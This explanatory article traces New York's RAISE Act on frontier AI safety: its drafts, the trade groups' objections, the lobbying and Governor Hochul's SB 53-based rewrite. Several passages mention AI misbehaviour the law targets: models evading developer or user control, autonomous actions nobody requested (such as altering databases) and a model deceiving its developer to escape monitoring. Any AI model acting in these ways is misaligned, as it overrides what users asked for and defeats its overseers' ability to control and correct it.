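# Technology trade groups' opposition to New York's RAISE Act

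## What did the RAISE Act require, and who opposed it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law that places safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025 as bill S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and a rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Technology trade groups opposed it throughout 2025, arguing that it would discourage innovation and add to a patchwork of state AI rules. Its sponsors replied that it covered only the largest developers and only catastrophic risks. Much of the dispute depends on which version of the bill a critic was reading, because the sponsors amended it twice in the four weeks before it passed.

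A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models by running an enormous number of calculations on text and other data. Lawmakers have tended to use the number of calculations to estimate how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be.

### The sponsors and the route to law

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the bill, which Bores wrote. Bores has a master's degree in computer science focused on machine learning and worked in industry for almost a decade, as he explained in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025). By then he was running for Congress, and AI policy was a large part of his pitch.

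A New York bill must pass both houses in the same wording before it goes to the governor, so Gounardes and Bores carried matching bills. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) records that the Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for its own on 12 June 2025. Both houses passed it that day, with what the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2025) called "overwhelming bipartisan support". BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, among the seventeen Senate sponsors.

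The governor acted six months later, a normal delay in Albany. The state constitution gives the governor ten days to decide on a bill, not counting Sundays, or thirty if the legislature has adjourned, but it sets no deadline for lawmakers to send the bill over. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains that when the Senate passes a bill first, as it did here, the sponsor can ask to have it held back.

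The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) lists four things a governor can do with a bill: sign it, veto it, let it become law unsigned, or negotiate chapter amendments. With chapter amendments, the governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature promises to pass agreed changes afterwards. This gives the governor far more influence over the wording than a choice between signing and vetoing, and it gives opponents who lost the vote another chance to change the text. The firm thought a veto override unlikely because it takes two-thirds of the legislature and the Senate no longer had a supermajority. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with an agreement on chapter amendments, and the changes that followed were large. For example, the penalty for repeat violations fell to $3 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

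### What the June bill required

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (a hundred trillion trillion), using computing that cost more than $100 million at published cloud prices. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* gives an estimate of 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, a tenth of the threshold. In the same article, in January 2025, Bores said of an early draft, "We're not talking about any model that exists right now."

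Only the final training run counted towards the cost. Salaries, failed experiments and earlier runs did not.

The definition also covered some smaller models. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The bill's duties fell only on a "large developer," a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Anyone who had trained a full-size frontier model automatically met the spending test, so in practice the test excluded firms that had only distilled a model or two. Universities were exempt when doing academic research. A company that bought the full rights to a frontier model also took on the duties.

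Everything else in the bill hangs on the term "critical harm". It meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, which a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had caused or "materially enabled". The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
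- through conduct by the model itself, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had done it.

Where another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if they were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Even a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would seem to fall outside the definition if a criminal gang used a model as a tool and people directed each step, because the attack would involve none of the listed weapons and the model would not be acting on its own.

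Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the company's protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity, and its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, including whether it could evade the control of its developer or user. It also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance. The company had to publish the protocol, with redactions allowed for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either office could request a copy with only the redactions required by federal law. The company also had to implement appropriate safeguards and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

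Beyond its paperwork requirements, the bill barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. "Deploy" covered a company's own use of a model and its release to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The company judged the risk itself and did not need state approval in advance, but the attorney general could challenge its judgement in court.

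After deploying a model, developers had to report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Critical harms counted as incidents, as did four lesser events if they gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk: a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified, and a short description.

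Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, either through civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or by seeking a court order. Private citizens had no right to sue under it.

### How the text changed

Bores told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and a second in December, and collected marked-up copies each time. The first draft predates Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, although that veto is often taken as the RAISE Act's starting point. Bores did learn from the fight over SB 1047, and the draft that MIT Technology Review saw in January 2025 kept that bill's safety plans and outside audits but dropped its new regulatory board, its public computing cluster and its requirement that companies be able to shut a model down completely.

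Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. The Assembly printed amended version A on 16 May and version B on 9 June, and the Senate printed the matching versions on 3 and 10 June. The table compares the March text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the two amended versions.

| Provision | March text | Version A | Version B (the June bill) |
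|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million, according to severity |
| Who receives protocols and incident reports | Attorney general | Homeland security division | Both |
| Annual audit by an outside party | Required | Required | Removed |
| Whistleblower protections | Included | Included | Removed |
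| Crimes by a model | "Limited human intervention" | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm inflicted by another person | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same | Counts only if the developer's part was substantial, the conduct foreseeable and the harm preventable |
| Contract terms that shift the developer's liability to users | Void | Void | Clause removed |
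| Company about to train its first frontier model at this scale | Must publish a protocol before training | Must send a protocol to the state before training | No duty before deployment |

Version A mostly changed how the act would be applied and enforced. It introduced flat penalties and a clause confining the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Version B made substantive cuts, nearly all of which favoured developers. It narrowed the definition of critical harm, counted only the final training run towards the computing cost, and expressly ruled out private lawsuits.

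The audit and the whistleblower protections were removed from the bill before the vote. The New York State Senate's print of version A has a section that forbids retaliation against employees who report a risk of critical harm, and a long subdivision that sets out the yearly audit. Version B contains neither, though it keeps an annual review that the developer carries out itself. Accounts written after the vote disagree about whether the two provisions survived. The newsletter Monday Morning Memo (2025), for instance, said the bill would "create protections for employees and whistleblowers". The mistake is easy to understand, since both provisions had been in every public version of the bill until days before the vote, and a hurried reader could take the annual review for an audit.

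### The opponents

The first joint protest came on 12 May 2025, four days before version A. In R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), nine signatories wrote to the leaders of both parties in both houses. Five were trade associations:

- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that places itself on the centre-left;
- the Business Software Alliance, for makers of business software;
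- the Software & Information Industry Association, for software, data and publishing companies;
- the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), for computer, communications and internet firms; and
- NetChoice, for online businesses.

Engine, which lobbies for startups, also signed, as did two think tanks with free-market leanings, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. The ninth signatory, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed as an individual. The signatories were writing about the March text, and they objected to compulsory audits and fines tied to computing costs, neither of which was in the bill that passed.

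Two of the associations also wrote separately. *CCIA Comments on New York AB 6453 RAISE Act* (Sepe, 2025) objected on 3 June to the clause voiding contract terms that shift liability. Version B of the bill deleted that clause six days later. NetChoice's policy director asked Hochul on 17 June to veto the version the legislature had passed, in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025).

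Tech:NYC, which represents New York City's technology companies, did not sign the May letter, although the letter's count of the state's AI startups came from a Tech:NYC report. After the California veto, the group published *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure*, which noted that legislators in Albany were about to consider something similar. On 18 June 2025, its president, Julie Samuels, issued a statement calling the bill well-intentioned but too burdensome, especially for smaller companies (Tech:NYC, 2025). The group's newsletter that day described its position as "strong opposition".

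The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the legislative leaders on 10 June, two days before the vote. It wrote on behalf of what it called the open source AI community, made up of model providers, developers, academics and nonprofits that work with models anyone can download and modify. It criticised the test of whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent misuse. That test first appeared in version B, so the Alliance, unlike the May signatories, was responding to nearly final wording.

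The American Innovators Network, a coalition of early-stage AI startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, represents what it calls "Little Tech". In June it circulated a memo against the RAISE Act and two other New York AI bills, and planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). It later ran a web page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, urging the public to ask Hochul for a veto. Few early-stage startups could have spent close to $100 million on training, so the network had to argue mainly from indirect effects.

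Advocacy groups that campaign for tighter rules on technology companies supported the act, including the Tech Oversight Project and Accountable Tech (2025), the latter alongside youth activists from around the country. Bores also claimed the backing of some venture capital firms, New York startups and academics, including two of the researchers known as the "godfathers of AI". But one critic of the industry, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told MIT Technology Review that defining harm only by catastrophe overlooked risks such as the surveillance of workers and the strain that data centres put on power grids.

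## Would the bill have chilled innovation?

In a June 2025 memo reported by City & State (2025), the American Innovators Network warned that the RAISE Act and other AI bills would "undermine New York's leadership as a hub for innovation and entrepreneurship". Nearly every opponent made a similar prediction, but their reasons differed. The text of the June bill mostly contradicts the claims about startups and lawsuits, while the concerns about open models and undefined standards are much better supported.

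### Complaints that the amendments overtook

Several points in the joint letter of 12 May, which the R Street Institute published, concerned the March text and no longer applied by the time of the vote. The signatories objected to "tying fines to a company's total compute spend and personnel headcount". They were right about computing costs when they wrote, but version A later replaced the percentages of those costs with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The new maximums equal the old ones for a developer that had spent $200 million on computing, so the change lowered the possible fines for companies that had spent more and doubled them for one that had spent $100 million. The signatories misread the bill on headcount. The March text, in the New York State Senate's print, allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee a company had retaliated against, payable to that employee,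 regardless of the size of the workforce.

The signatories also warned that the bill might require "affirmative approval before a model can be introduced", but no version did. The closest provision was the early duty to file a safety protocol before training a first model at this scale, though no office could reject the protocol or make the company wait.

About thirty investors, including Fred Wilson and Ron Conway, wrote to legislative leaders on 29 May, asking lawmakers to reconsider the bill's auditing and liability provisions. In the letter, which appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), they argued that few qualified AI auditors existed, so compulsory audits would cause delays and give an unproven industry power over product development. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded while the audits were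 still in the bill, Bores compared them to SOC 2, a security audit that large technology companies already demand of their suppliers. But he accepted that auditors might become too close to the companies paying them. Eleven days after the letter, version B removed the audit and narrowed the test for harm caused by other people.

### Startups

The May signatories expected compliance to fall hardest on "upstart model developers", and Tech:NYC spoke of "heavy compliance burdens on businesses, especially startups and smaller companies". Brianna January of Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", a remark quoted in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause reading of the bill by thezvi, a newsletter writer who supports it. The bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, disagreed, writing in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* that it "imposes no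 burden on any academic or startup".

The thresholds in the June bill can be applied to some hypothetical companies, with all costs priced at published cloud rates.

| Company | Has it trained a frontier model? | Is it a large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Startup that spends $3 million distilling a frontier model | No, because a distilled model must cost more than $5 million | No |
| Startup that spends $6 million distilling a frontier model | Yes | No, because it has spent $6 million of the required $100 million |
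| Lab with no revenue that spends $150 million on one final training run, above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Lab with no revenue that spends $150 million on three final runs of $50 million each | No, because no single run costs more than $100 million | No |

The $3 million startup would have no duties under the bill, even if it distilled fifty such models, because none of them would count towards the $100 million total. The $6 million startup would have to produce seventeen models at that cost before the duties applied to it.

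A lab that spent $150 million on one training run would have taken on the full set of duties even if it had no revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be doing large training runs with no revenue. The sponsors' claim of "no burden on any startup" was therefore too strong if "startup" includes young companies with nine-figure training budgets. Their op-ed also described the companies covered as spending "hundreds of millions of dollars annually", but the bill's $100 million threshold applied to spending over a developer's whole life. Still, such a lab would not have needed a published protocol until it released the model or began using it for something other than training and evaluation.

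The American Innovators Network claimed that the $100 million threshold covered "all of the research" a company put into a model over its lifetime, "so every startup will eventually be covered". The total was cumulative, but it included only the final training runs of frontier models, so a company could train small models for decades without adding to it.

The network also argued that more efficient training would bring more small developers over the threshold. Efficiency would more likely keep them below it, since a cheaper run is less likely to cost $100 million. The AI Alliance called the computing threshold "a bad proxy for actual risk" because small, efficient models already competed with the largest. That is a good criticism, but it implies that the bill would miss dangerous models and gives small companies no reason to fear being covered.

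Bores put the number of companies covered at "still single digits", or perhaps just into double digits. But Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that Jack Clark, co-founder of the frontier model developer Anthropic, said the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies" and found some of its key definitions too broad or unclear.

Most startups don't train frontier models but build products on other companies' models, so the bill could have affected them only indirectly. Building an application on a covered model created no duties, and neither did ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with extra examples. A developer might have passed on its compliance costs, but these look small. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading language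 models to estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These are chatbots' guesses, based on an older version of the bill that required audits. But even at $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to about $560,000, less than 0.6% of the smallest training cost that could make a company a large developer.

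A more serious possibility is that developers would have delayed models or withheld them from New York. Tech:NYC feared that the session's AI bills would keep finance, advertising and medicine from adopting new tools. The RAISE Act did not restrict those industries' use of AI, so it would have had this effect only if developers gave up the New York market. Leaving would have cost a company that sells access to a closed model a great deal of revenue and spared it only a modest amount of paperwork, though a company that gives its model away would have had less to lose.

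### Misuse by other people

NetChoice complained in its veto request that the bill "misplaces liability on developers instead of malicious actors". Hedger compared this to holding a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds. CCIA (2025) said the bill would expose developers to lawsuits "for things they did not cause or intend".

The June bill did not give anyone a right to compensation for a critical harm. The attorney general could seek penalties only when a developer broke one of the bill's duties, so a developer that had met those duties would not be in violation if a criminal misused its model. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer played a substantial part in it and the harm was both foreseeable and preventable. The bill also preserved a developer's right to argue in court that someone else was responsible.

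CCIA added that the bill would ban "standard safeguards" and remove legal protections developers relied on. This complaint fits a clause that voided contracts shifting liability to users, but version B had deleted that clause eight days before CCIA's statement of 17 June.

Some legal risk would have remained because the bill left other laws untouched. Victims could still have brought ordinary negligence claims, and they might have cited a breach of the bill's duties as evidence of carelessness.

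Hedger had a stronger case against the wording. The bill asked for "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" risk, and barred deployments that created an "unreasonable risk", without defining any of these terms. On the podcast, Bores called the reasonable-person standard a "totally unsatisfying answer", though a well-established one in law, and argued that more specific rules would soon be out of date. The host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out how hard the standard is to apply here. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people means 100 expected deaths, and nobody can measure a model's risk that finely. The June bill did not indicate whether such a chance would be unreasonable. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that, as with many laws, much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

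### Open models

The AI Alliance predicted that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models, whose weights anyone can download. It argued that developers cannot control what others do with open models, so they could not meet a duty to anticipate and reduce misuse. The investors went further and said that individual developers and small teams would face prohibitive risks.

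The investors' claim is wrong, since people working at that scale would fall far below the thresholds. The Alliance's argument is better. The bill had no separate rule for open models, though it accommodated them in some ways. It required cybersecurity protections only for models within the developer's control, and it did not treat deliberately publishing weights as a safety incident in itself. But a company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, block accounts and withdraw a feature. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The same "unreasonable risk" test would therefore be harder for an open model to pass. In a dispute over misuse, the attorney general could also argue that keeping the weights private was the "alternative design" that would have prevented the harm.

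Bores did not really deny this. He told Labenz that "the bill's agnostic" and that developers should weigh the risks of an open release as they would those of any other. He asked whether critics thought any capability, such as help with making powerful bioweapons, should be kept from the public. If so, the remaining dispute was about which capabilities to withhold. Bores added that no product then on the market seemed to reach the bill's threshold, and that lawmakers could amend the law if it began to shut down open development. Labenz broadly favoured the bill but still expected that it might lead Meta to hold back a future version of Llama, its open model.

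"De facto ban" overstates the effect, because developers could still release open models that added little to the risk of catastrophe. The effect would grow as models became more capable, and it is the most plausible way the bill could have hurt startups. If a developer held back an open model, or wrote a licence that excluded New York users, local companies would have to pay for a closed model or use an older one. The Alliance predicted this. Whether the harm to startups would have been justified depends on how dangerous the withheld model would have been, which neither side could know in 2025.

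### Incident reports and published protocols

The day after the vote, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) criticised a "vague and unworkable incident reporting scheme" and said that publishing safety protocols would create "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". In the same statement, BSA also criticised compulsory audits and private lawsuits, but those complaints concerned a different bill, the New York AI Act.

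The charge of vagueness has some merit. One type of reportable incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Labenz observed that coding assistants already did this regularly, for instance by altering a database without being asked. Bores replied that such an event mattered only if it also gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A janitor glimpsing code on an unlocked screen would not count, but China stealing the code would. That condition excludes trivial cases, but the bill did not specify how large the increase had to be. Labenz also asked about Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot in India, which, as he recalled it, went ahead without the approval of a safety board Microsoft shared with OpenAI. Bores said that a similar lapse with a more powerful model "might" qualify. If the bill's author was unsure, a company's lawyers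 would be too, and they would probably advise reporting anything doubtful.

The claim that the bill was unworkable is harder to defend. The required report was so brief that thezvi drafted a sample in two sentences, and the 72-hour deadline is common for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

The bill's redaction clause weakens BSA's roadmap objection. A developer could remove whatever was necessary to protect public safety, as far as the developer could reasonably predict the danger. Because the developer decided what to remove, it could describe its tests in general terms and withhold details that would help an attacker. But a developer might still fail to foresee that a published detail would be useful to someone, and the fuller copies that state offices could request might leak. The June bill had no clause shielding those copies from public-records requests, so the state would have had to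 rely on exemptions in existing law.

### Compelled speech

NetChoice also raised a constitutional objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Hedger cited *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about a California law on websites, in which the federal appeals court for the western states observed that requiring businesses to give opinions on their sites' potential harms compels speech. Hedger argued that making AI companies describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm" created the same problem.

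That decision does not bind federal courts in New York, which belong to a different circuit. The June bill also required a different kind of disclosure. A developer had to publish its precautions and testing method and keep the test results on file, but it did not have to publish the results or any opinion on how dangerous its model was. One of the sponsors blurred this difference. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, said the bill required companies to publish "risk evaluations", which would have been closer to the disclosures at issue in California.

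The objection to the publication requirement has some basis, because a company that must describe "reasonable protections" against mass death publicly accepts that its product might contribute to it. But if a judge had struck down that requirement, the remaining duties would have survived under the bill's severability clause.

### Whether New York needed the law

The May signatories called the bill "premature" and said its supporters had not shown that it would "meaningfully advance AI safety". In a letter to Hochul, Chamber of Progress said there was no "demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". The American Innovators Network said the bill duplicated existing work because many developers already followed safety protocols.

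The sponsors answered that competition gives an advantage to companies that cut corners on safety, and that a legal minimum would remove it. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores imagined one company that spends six months on safety testing and a rival that spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores wrote that laboratories were already shortening their evaluations, and told Transformer that companies had not honored the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

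The sponsors relied heavily on the industry for evidence of the danger. In their op-ed they quoted OpenAI's statement that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world was not taking such warnings seriously, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) presented his comments as an argument for the bill. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had also agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI, which *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) took as proof that developers could work under such rules. Their agreement is decent evidence against the claim that such rules are "unworkable", at least for the companies that signed.

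None of this evidence shows how much risk the bill would have removed. The sponsors argued that complying would be cheap because responsible companies already did most of what the bill required, but also that the bill was necessary because companies were cutting corners. Both can be true if the purpose is to stop backsliding, but the more companies already do what the bill requires, the smaller its benefit. That overlap also weakens the network's claim, since a law that merely duplicates existing practice is unlikely to "crush" anyone.

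Bores limited the bill to catastrophes partly because other legislators were already working on present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, while few were working on what more advanced models might do. The high threshold was also a compromise. Bores expected any company's board to accept a policy of not causing 100 deaths. When Labenz remarked that about that many people die on American roads each day, Bores replied that the bill counted only deaths from the listed weapons or from what the two called automated crime, not ordinary accidents. The limit made the bill narrower than the case for it. Bores's article warns of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but on the podcast Bores said the bill did not require companies to address cyber risk because "maybe that ship has sailed". The June bill would still have covered a cyberattack that a model carried out on its own, though.

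The May signatories said the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for universities, and asked why any models should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous. The bill did not name the project, but it did exempt academic research. Bores said this was because universities lack the commercial incentive to skip a safety plan. His reason is consistent with the argument about competition, although a dangerous model would be no safer if a university built it.

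Rinehart thought the bill had the wrong target, because the real danger of a chemical or biological weapon lies in access to the ingredients, and safety training inside a model does little to stop a determined attacker. Rinehart cited the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call this weakness "model brittleness", and noted that leading companies increasingly relied on filters, monitoring and human oversight outside the model. The June bill called for "technical and organizational protocols" and left the choice of safeguards to the developer, so a company could have met its duties largely with external controls. Brittleness matters most for open models, where those controls disappear. The argument about ingredients is stronger, but it does not apply to crimes a model commits by itself, and a state can restrict dangerous materials and regulate models at the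 same time.

### The cybersecurity comparison

Bores answered the charge that regulation drives companies away by pointing to New York's earlier security rules, after which, he wrote, "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware". The state introduced cybersecurity requirements for financial institutions in 2017, and in 2019 the SHIELD Act extended data-security duties to any business holding New Yorkers' information. Like the RAISE Act, these rules made companies adopt a security programme, document it and report breaches.

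Moving an office to another state would not have avoided either the SHIELD Act or the RAISE Act, because coverage depended on the data under the first and on the model under the second. The SHIELD Act applied to far more businesses, including small ones.

Bores's comparison with the 2017 security rules for banks is weaker as evidence about innovation. Wall Street survived, so the rules were not ruinous, but that does not show what they cost or what companies would have built without them. Banks have licences, staff and clients in New York that they cannot easily abandon, while a developer can exclude the state from a free model's licence. Security specialists also had decades of experience with breaches by 2017, whereas methods for testing frontier models were new and disputed. Finally, Bores describes nothing in the earlier rules like the June bill's ban on deploying a product that poses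 an unreasonable risk, which is the provision most likely to stop a launch.

Investment figures cannot settle the question either. The investors' letter cited more than $27 billion invested in New York City's AI companies since 2019, and amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law* gives $28.5 billion as the city's venture capital total for 2024, across all industries. Both figures predate the bill's passage, so they serve only as baselines. Later figures could offer some evidence of investors' expectations, especially if New York's share of national AI funding diverged from that of states without such a law. A rise in the total would prove little while AI investment was growing everywhere, and a fall could have many causes. No company has to comply until 1 January 2027, when a rewritten version of the law takes effect, so the predictions about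 the June bill itself will never be tested directly.

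## What did the opposition change, and what became of the bill?

The trade groups asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. She signed it only after the legislature agreed to replace nearly all its text with language from a California law. The rewrite removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. It also added a state office that the largest developers must fund.

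### The campaign for a veto

Five days after the vote, NetChoice and CCIA called for a veto. Hedger urged Hochul to support federal regulation instead. In May, Chamber of Progress and its co-signatories had asked lawmakers to enforce existing laws and target specific misuses of AI rather than regulate the models. In a later letter to Hochul, quoted by Transformer, Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and "a concrete benefit to public welfare".

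The American Innovators Network's spending was the most visible. Transformer found from state disclosure records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025. One firm, J Strategies, agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting supporters and organising petitions and social media posts. The contracts covered the network's work across the state, so it is unclear how much was spent on the RAISE Act.

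The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. It spent almost $60,000 of that on Google ads about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times. Some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his child-safety legislation two years earlier. Bores said some AI companies had engaged seriously with his drafts, while venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest edits and then tried to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". The sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that their opponents had spent "millions", but gave no breakdown. Transformer's total for the network was at least $300,000.

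Supporters campaigned too. Labour groups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill, and Transformer cited polling that put public support at 84%. On 12 December more than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Their letter, published by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), overstated the bill's reach by saying it would stop a company from releasing a model that encouraged self-harm in minors. The June bill set a much higher threshold and would have stopped such a release only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

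### Hochul's rewrite

By the time the parents wrote, Hochul had an alternative in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which that state's governor had signed on 29 September. The law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

On 9 December Hochul sent the legislature a "redline", a copy of the bill marked up with her proposed changes. Two people who had read it told Issie Lapowsky, a journalist writing for Transformer, that Hochul had replaced the entire text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), whose reporter saw the document, confirmed that it closely matched SB 53.

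The redline also dropped the provision on distilled models. A source complained that this "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained models by distillation. The complaint overstates the effect, because the June bill's $100 million spending test also applied to companies that distilled models.

The sponsors regained some provisions in the following days. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, and only once they knew it had happened. The agreed text restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believed an incident had occurred. It also required companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than only how they "approach" them, as in Hochul's draft. The maximum fine for repeat violations rose from $1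 million in her draft to $3 million. The sponsors did not regain the spending test or the deployment ban.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval memo, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She called the agreed changes "certain clarifications" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), which understated an amendment that repeals the whole article and writes a new one. She also listed 72-hour incident reports among the additions, although the June bill already required them.

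Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March (Davis Polk, 2026). The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law and eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

### The June bill and the final law

The table compares the June bill with the chapter amendment, using the New York State Senate's published text of each.

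| Provision | June bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Companies that have trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models | Companies that have trained, or started training, a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
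| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Oversight office | None; reports go to the attorney general and the homeland security division | New office within the Department of Financial Services |

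The audits and whistleblower protections were cut in version B of the bill, not by Hochul. The final law does require large frontier developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how much those assessors were involved in testing each new model.

The deadline for incident reports stayed at 72 hours, but companies must now report far fewer events. The June bill required them to report the theft of a model's weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If China stole the code for a frontier model, which was Bores's own example of a reportable incident, the company would not have to report it until someone was hurt. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The company must report this even if no one has been hurt,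 provided it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The final law is broader in other respects. Its harm threshold is lower, and it expressly covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It also covers harm from a model that evades its developer's control, whether or not the model commits a crime. Large frontier developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

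The change from computing costs to revenue matters most for labs that train powerful models before they have anything to sell. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a lab with no revenue that spent $150 million on one training run above 10^26 operations. Under the final law, that lab must publish a short report with each new model on matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework, publish risk assessments or register with the state. Its remaining duties have little force because the penalties section names only large frontier developers.

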